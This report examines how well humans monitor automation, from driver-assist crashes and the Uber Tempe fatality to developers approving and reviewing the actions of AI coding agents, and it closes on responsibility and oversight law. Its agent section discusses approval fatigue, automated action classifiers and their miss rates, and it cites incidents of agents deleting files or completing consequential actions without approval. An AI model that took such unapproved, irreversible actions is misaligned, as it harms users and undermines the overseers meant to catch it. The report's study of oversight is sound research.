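The monitoring system recorded the Ford's driver as looking at the windshield for all of the last 5 seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture the same camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a man in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone there. The system recorded him as looking at the windshield whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits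 on the steering column, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the glass.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the driver had received an alert for looking away, and the NTSB thought she probably used the phone in a way that avoided another alert. She had also been drinking, and the investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired.

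Speeding took away much of the time she had to react. The shape of the road let a driver see the Hyundai from about 160 metres away. Assuming equally hard braking, she had about 2.8 seconds to start braking at 71 miles an hour, but would have had 6.5 seconds at the speed limit. Another car just ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of that time.

The Ford's sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence of 0, and emergency braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help the driver.

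Both drivers passed the camera's check without paying attention to the road. The driver in Philadelphia faced the windshield but was probably looking at her phone, which a better-placed camera could detect. The driver in San Antonio looked at the road too briefly, which a system that adds up short glances could detect. But tracking where a driver looks can't show whether she understands that she will have to brake. In the Swedish track experiments, some drivers saw the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it.

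### Causes, recommendations and rules

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction and overreliance. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit that speed as contributing causes. The car had a feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 miles an hour over the limit.

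It is reasonable to infer that the driver in San Antonio relied too much on the automation, but it isn't certain, because people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. Still, a car at 75 miles an hour travels 167 metres in 5 seconds, and few drivers would look away twice for that long if they were also steering. In Philadelphia, alcohol is another strong explanation, since a driver that drunk would have been dangerous without any automation.

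In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford revise driver monitoring in its new vehicles so that it warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and gives alerts early enough to minimise time looking away. It also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and allow less speeding. The agency asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, to require similar monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. It also asked NHTSA to require better crash records and automatic crash reports to manufacturers, and asked the Department of Transportation to issue design guidelines.

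Ford's public response was noncommittal. According to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, the company promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and noted that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures. The system could have worked as designed and still let two drivers stop monitoring it.

NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise separately. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford blamed most incidents on inattention or misuse. Ford said the system is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", and cited more than half a billion miles of use. The claim depends on drivers paying attention, which these crashes put in doubt. Ford may also have an incomplete count of crashes, since it learned of the San Antonio crash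 from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators called. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of cars from two other manufacturers, which found that cars with Level 2 systems did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and set July 2026 as the date for extending the requirement to all new vehicles. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, applies stricter criteria than Ford's system met.

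| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Alert after repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

These criteria might have helped in both cases. A 3-second limit would have alerted the San Antonio driver at least 2 seconds sooner each time. It isn't clear whether the rule on repeated looks would have triggered another alert in time, because the car didn't record everywhere he looked between alerts. In Philadelphia, a system that met the criteria could have detected the phone, but an alert might have done little to help a driver so impaired. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that new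 cars detect alcohol impairment and limit or prevent driving.

Automatic braking can help even if the driver never looks up. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, including at night. Between 62 and 90, emergency braking must activate, but the rule doesn't set how much it must slow the car. The NTSB calculates that if a car going 74 miles an hour starts braking at the distance needed to stop from 62, it would hit the vehicle ahead at about 39. In one analysis of rear-end crashes, the chance of a serious or fatal injury was about 76 percent at 74 miles an hour and less than 1 percent at 39.

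### Artificial test signals

Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem, since almost no bag contains a bomb. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The software notifies the screener when she catches or misses an inserted weapon.

This makes signals more common and gives her feedback on misses, which she rarely gets with real signals. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. In later experiments with simulated baggage, the group found that people who rarely saw targets had become more reluctant to report them but no less able to perceive them. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people willing to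 report targets after they became rare again and the feedback stopped.

People are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a sudden, obvious hazard, people missed 57 percent of the hazards.

Test signals also let an employer measure a monitor's performance without waiting for rare failures. If one in every 100 checks contains a test signal, the employer can observe 10 responses in 1,000 checks.

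However, if test signals work mainly by making people more willing to report a target, they will also increase false alarms. Test signals can only prepare people for failures that resemble them, so a screener may become good at spotting weapons from the software's library and still miss an unfamiliar bomb. She may also assume that a real threat is another test. And some tasks can't be tested safely. Software can remove a fictional gun from a picture before anyone opens the bag, but a car that drifts out of its lane on a motorway to test the driver creates a real danger if the driver doesn't respond.

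### Handing the task back

Another approach is to return the automated task to the person for a while and then automate it again. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during use. The person has to read the instruments to do the task, which may refresh her knowledge of how they behave and get her used to looking at them.

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 over three half-hour sessions, using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiments. Midway through the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the automatic routine for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Comparison groups kept the automation throughout.

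Everyone detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Once the gauges were automatic again, both groups that had done the task manually for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures than before. But the comparison groups had no interruption, so the experiment can't separate the effect of doing the task from the effect of a break in routine. Mackworth's telephone call also improved detection, and it involved no practice.

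Each time a car returns control, the driver has to take over, which can bring delays and unsteady steering. A system that returns control on a timer may do so in heavy traffic, while one that waits for a quiet stretch gives the driver less useful practice. Frequent changes also make it easier to lose track of who is in control. People buy hands-free driving to avoid steering, so they may switch off a system that keeps returning the task.

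Sharing control continuously avoids these handovers. Some Level 2 cars follow the lane less exactly and let the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off. The NTSB cites research suggesting that this keeps drivers more engaged because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Another study it cites found that drivers did more unrelated activities with later systems that steered for longer without interruption than with earlier ones from the same manufacturer. Less noticeable imperfections would explain why better steering can lead to poorer monitoring. But shared steering only works while the driver's hands are on the wheel, and BlueCruise's main attraction is hands-free driving.

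### Training that includes failures

People who have only seen a machine succeed may not believe a warning that it can fail. Training can let them see failures for themselves, giving them a reason to check its work.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also tested whether seeing automation fail during training makes people check it more, in their 2008 study of a simulated life-support system. All 24 participants knew that the diagnostic aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice, though still not all of it. The training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis, but with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in those errors.

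It also tested people soon after training, and car owners may gradually forget what they learned over months of uneventful trips. Failure training can also be too specific. On the Swedish track, experiencing the lane drift did not prepare drivers for the obstacle.

Ford had early evidence that explaining a system's limits is difficult. Jacobs reports that in Ford's trial of Super Cruise, General Motors' similar system, 80 percent of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. Ford says it redesigned its displays and reworded its alerts before selling BlueCruise. An IIHS survey cited by the NTSB found that the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across three manufacturers.

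The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with BlueCruise as a factor in the San Antonio crash, because the driver had owned the car from new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and could describe the system afterwards. But he may not have known that cruise control was deliberately designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling above 65 miles an hour, which the owner's manual did not mention. Training can only cover limits that the manufacturer discloses.

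### Scheduled manual practice

Operators can practise working without automation to counter the loss of skill. In January 2013, the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Six months later, a Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco, and investigators criticised the airline for emphasising full use of automation and discouraging manual flight.

The evidence for regular practice comes mainly from comparisons between pilots, such as Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of long-haul and short-haul pilots. These groups differ in other ways, including fatigue and the aircraft they fly. A stronger test would assign similar pilots to different amounts of manual flying for a year and then compare how they handle the same failures.

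Practice has to match the skill that is fading. A few hand-flown landings in good weather would do little to improve the navigation and fault diagnosis that Casner's pilots found hard, or to prepare a crew to fly at high altitude without a reliable airspeed reading, as the Air France 447 crew had to. Pilots can rehearse these situations safely in a simulator, but simulator time is expensive, and pilots who know they are there to practise failures are unlikely to be surprised.

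Hand-flying on passenger flights costs less, but it uses attention that a pilot may need for the radio or other traffic, which is a reason to do it when workload is low and a colleague is monitoring. Most drivers already get manual practice on roads where their system doesn't work, though rarely in emergencies at motorway speed. More practice at the controls would probably not have prevented either BlueCruise crash, since neither driver touched the brake.

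## People supervising AI software agents

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most of the evidence about supervising agents concerns coding agents, which write software. A developer using one may have to approve its actions, such as deleting a folder, while it works, and she reviews the code afterwards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could erase a database while writing a program that has no faults.

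### How agents differ from cars

The last column of the table gives predictions from research on older automation, not findings about agents.

| Feature | Driver of a Level 2 car | Supervisor of a coding agent | Predicted effect on the agent's supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare errors are | Months may pass between failures | Dangerous actions are rare, but coding mistakes are more common | Complacency and reluctance to object, mainly when approving actions |
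| Time pressure | Often seconds | None while the agent waits for approval | Slow takeovers matter less |
| Whether she can undo an error | Not after a crash | Usually, but not after sending an email | Late detection does less harm |
| Whether she can check later | Too late to help | She can test and reread code | The vigilance decrement matters less |
| How much she must review | One road | Sometimes hundreds of requests or thousands of lines | Overload is likelier than underload |
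| Whether she could do the task alone | Nearly always | Not always | Missing knowledge and fading skill matter more |

Some of these differences should make supervision much easier. The driver approaching a stopped car at 70 miles an hour had about four seconds to start braking, but a developer can leave a request unanswered overnight. A defect in code also stays until someone fixes it, and the vigilance decrement matters less for signals that persist.

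Lack of expertise is a bigger problem when supervising software agents than when supervising cars. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's non-technical staff regularly use its coding agent, Codex, for technical work such as automation and debugging. Bainbridge described the problem of judging a machine that does the job better than its supervisor, and this problem is worse when the supervisor could never do the job.

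In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. A user has to pursue her own goal, approve actions and foresee their consequences, while the agent produces plans and commands faster than she can read them. As she hands over more of the thinking, she gets less practice at critical judgement. Because companies train AI models on human feedback, careless approvals could also create a feedback loop, reinforcing behaviour that a careful user would have rejected. The paper recommends adding pauses at important decisions, rotating supervisors and preserving their skills.

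This is a position paper without new data, and much of it applies older automation research to agents. Its prediction that skills will fade is plausible given the endoscopy study in Poland, but the AI in that study only marked suspicious areas on a screen. A direct test would measure how well developers work without an agent before and after several months of using one.

### Approving actions one at a time

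*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines approval fatigue as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval.

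Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The other 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. At 30 seconds each, a person would need six hours to read all 720 requests carefully. By Moray's argument, skimming them could be reasonable, unless one of the seven rejected actions would have done serious damage.

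Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, each tester received a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

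Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. As in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure, either the vigilance decrement or complacency could explain this decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates also come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least carefully from the start.

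The results suggest that a person would add little to the automated check. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers rejected only 6 of those, or about 5 percent. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers rejected would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than auto mode alone. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked less dangerous to people.

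Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers might read more carefully when their own data is at risk. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment, so the results can't show whether harmful commands got through because they were hard to tell from harmless ones or because of a reluctance to block commands. Simon Willison, a programmer, agreed on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that auto mode would still have missed 11 percent of the harmful commands.

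Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but even an attentive user can't tell what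 it would do without opening the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

Experienced users let an AI agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent at 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

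That interpretation is reasonable, but the data can't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of errors, because nobody counted the errors they missed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. About 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with catching errors.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Such a question is similar to a takeover request in a car. But an agent that is confident in a mistake won't ask, so it fails without alerting the user.

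### Checking finished work

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake, while others realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without evaluating it.

They then ran an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had an error that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. They told participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

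Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases and recognised the problem in 30 of those.

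Four of the six tasks contained an error, so rarity can't explain these results. Participants often had trouble knowing what to test. Those who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, compared with 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The Amsterdam pilots needed only to pay attention, but attention alone won't make a beginner think of testing a refund.

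After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. This fits the evidence that experiencing failures makes people better monitors, although practice may also have helped.

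A visible failure may also briefly improve checking. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may not be real.

Success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the 39 percent is not a general catch rate. The study also had no group that wrote the code by hand, and people might have overlooked some of the same requirements without an agent.

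### More code than people can review

At work, people may also have too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling its engineers' output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests and tracks 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which another developer usually reviews before someone merges it into the main code. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written.

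| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have done as much detailed reviewing as before, spread over far more code. Rest breaks might help tired monitors, but they would not give reviewers the extra hours this work requires.

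The study found no drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

He and his colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality. The merge rate is a weak measure when review has become more lenient. Developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem, so a company that reads less of its code might find fewer defects even if the code contains more. Neither measure would reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain.

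Public software projects show a less uniform decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among the contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, and it later fell below 30 percent.

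Other studies differ on how common unreviewed changes are. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost none without review. That study calculated a rate for each project first, so the largest projects didn't dominate the result. In projects that did skip reviews, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. Developers may be saving their attention for riskier changes, which would be sensible if they judge the risks well.

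Fast approval isn't necessarily careless. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but wrote more comments on those from four of the five agents studied. Developers may have merged the agents' changes faster because those changes were smaller and more focused.

### Why agents may be easier to supervise than cars

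A developer doesn't have to catch every error as it happens, because she can run tests, ask a colleague to review the code, and restore an earlier version if a problem appears later. An automated check can also examine every action without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Even if people monitor agents less well than they monitor cars, each error they miss may do much less harm.

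Anthropic estimated in a February study that 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions by agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about 8 that no one could undo. A company could let the agent take the others without approval and ask a person to approve those 8, which she might have time to read properly. This would work only if the irreversible actions were identified correctly, and the 0.8 percent estimate came from an AI model's judgement.

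People and agents may also notice different errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person working with several AI agents detected only 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that one group of agents introduced. But agents could correct one another, often by examining code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

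These safeguards have limits. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the supplied checks, and asking the same agent to review its own work is not an independent check. A reversible error can also do permanent harm before anyone notices it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 60 of 695 incidents as visible failures that people had no meaningful chance to stop in time. In some of them, the agent completed a consequential action without pausing for approval.

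Agents' work may also be unusually easy to check in software, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study. Developers can often run a program to see whether it works. A lawyer can't test a contract that way, so to find a missing clause she may have to read the whole document as carefully as if she had drafted it.

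## Who is responsible when the human monitor misses a failure

Suppose the lawyer overlooks the missing clause and her client loses money. The client will probably blame her rather than the company that built the agent. Whether that is fair depends on which kind of responsibility he means.

A person is causally responsible for an accident if acting differently would have prevented it or made it less likely. Many people can be causally responsible at once, including some who did nothing wrong. A person is morally responsible if she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew and could control. Legal responsibility covers what a court can impose, such as a criminal sentence or damages, and does not always require blame. In many countries, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

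A person has a moral duty to do something only if she is able to do it, a principle that philosophers call "ought implies can" and usually trace to Immanuel Kant. If nobody can watch a reliable machine for months without missing something, then nobody has a duty to do so.

But "able" can mean able on one occasion or able every time. Nearly anyone can watch the road for the next ten seconds, but nobody can do so without a lapse through a year of shifts. The principle therefore excuses an occasional lapse, but not a decision to stop watching. It also leaves the employer with a duty to plan for lapses, because the employer is able to do so. An operator can't know on which day her attention will lapse, but a company with hundreds of operators can be almost certain that some of them will miss something.

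### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with a driving system it was still developing, so it employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

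She and her lawyers gave different accounts of what she was doing, but in both she was looking away from the road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but its data showed no such use. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

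Uber's system detected Herzberg much earlier than Vasquez did.

| Time before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified the object as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Classified it as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around it |
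| 1.2 s | Classified it as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the system reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that the object was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

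Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about hard braking for false alarms. If the hardest braking Uber allowed couldn't prevent a collision, the system didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear.

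That left Vasquez as the only safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, whereas Vasquez had left herself about one second. The average takeover time in experiments on urgent takeovers was 2.25 seconds, so an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely and harder to catch. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos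 before the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency identifies causes but does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

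The NTSB also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and it called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which may well have taught her that she could look away. But complacency explains only part of what she did, because she chose to start streaming a television show about three minutes before the car reached a public road that night.

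### The prosecution

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter to that office, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

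Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that because Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor said that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Both could be right. The article raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez only needed to be looking at the road a few seconds earlier, and she could have been. Uber could also have kept a second person in the car or watched the videos it was already recording, but no criminal court considered whether it should have.

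### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, opens with the Tempe crash. She argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system can absorb moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the people behind it. Elish calls operators moral crumple zones when people wrongly hold them responsible even though they had little control over what the system did.

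One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had also put up with a recurring clog in the pipes for weeks instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage hid what designers, managers and regulators had done.

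A few well-known accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. The idea also isn't enough to decide a case, because someone first has to establish how much control the operator had. For example, the Three Mile Island operators had misleading instruments, while Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road.

Drivers who ignore clear instructions are at fault whatever the company did, as Vasquez and the drunk driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash were. This is an obvious reply to Elish, but the company can be at fault too. And it's fair to hold people to an instruction only if they can follow it. Drivers can keep their eyes on the road for any given minute, but they can't guarantee that they'll never miss a failure. An operator who watched conscientiously and still missed Herzberg would have been a moral crumple zone if prosecutors had charged her. Vasquez fits that description less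 well, though Elish's complaint still applies to Uber's escaping prosecution entirely.

### Rules that require human oversight

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The Act leaves cars mostly to separate EU rules on vehicles. Companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that the overseer can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

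The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

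Article 14 puts its duties on companies rather than on the overseer, as "ought implies can" suggests it should. Its treatment of automation bias is weaker, because instructions don't prevent the bias. It also doesn't require companies to measure how many of the system's errors their overseers catch. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This helps only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes.

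*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, in Green's view, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and to submit both to public review before adopting it.

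The Tempe crash illustrates his point, although Uber was a company rather than an agency. Uber's engineers could accept a system that held back emergency braking because a person in the car was supposed to brake instead.

Oversight rules may still be worth keeping. A monitor who catches half of a machine's failures prevents a lot of harm. A rejected applicant can explain her circumstances to an official, who can then correct a wrong decision by the algorithm. Stop buttons and understandable outputs are also useful even if overseers often fail to use them.

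The disagreement is largely about what would happen without the rule. If an agency would otherwise abandon a bad system, requiring an overseer does harm by making the system look acceptable. But if the agency would use it anyway, removing the overseer takes away a check without replacing it. Lawmakers could give both sides most of what they want by keeping the requirement and adding Green's demand for evidence, so that a company couldn't count an overseer as a safeguard until it had tested how many errors she catches.

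### Moving liability to the company

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to step in immediately. A company takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or careless driving. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she must do so within a set period, after which she is liable like any other driver.

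This matches legal responsibility to ability much better than a rule requiring people to pay attention. But it doesn't protect someone supervising a Level 2 car, who is still legally the driver. It wouldn't have protected Vasquez either, because her car depended on her to monitor it. The Act does address one source of confusion about these cars by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

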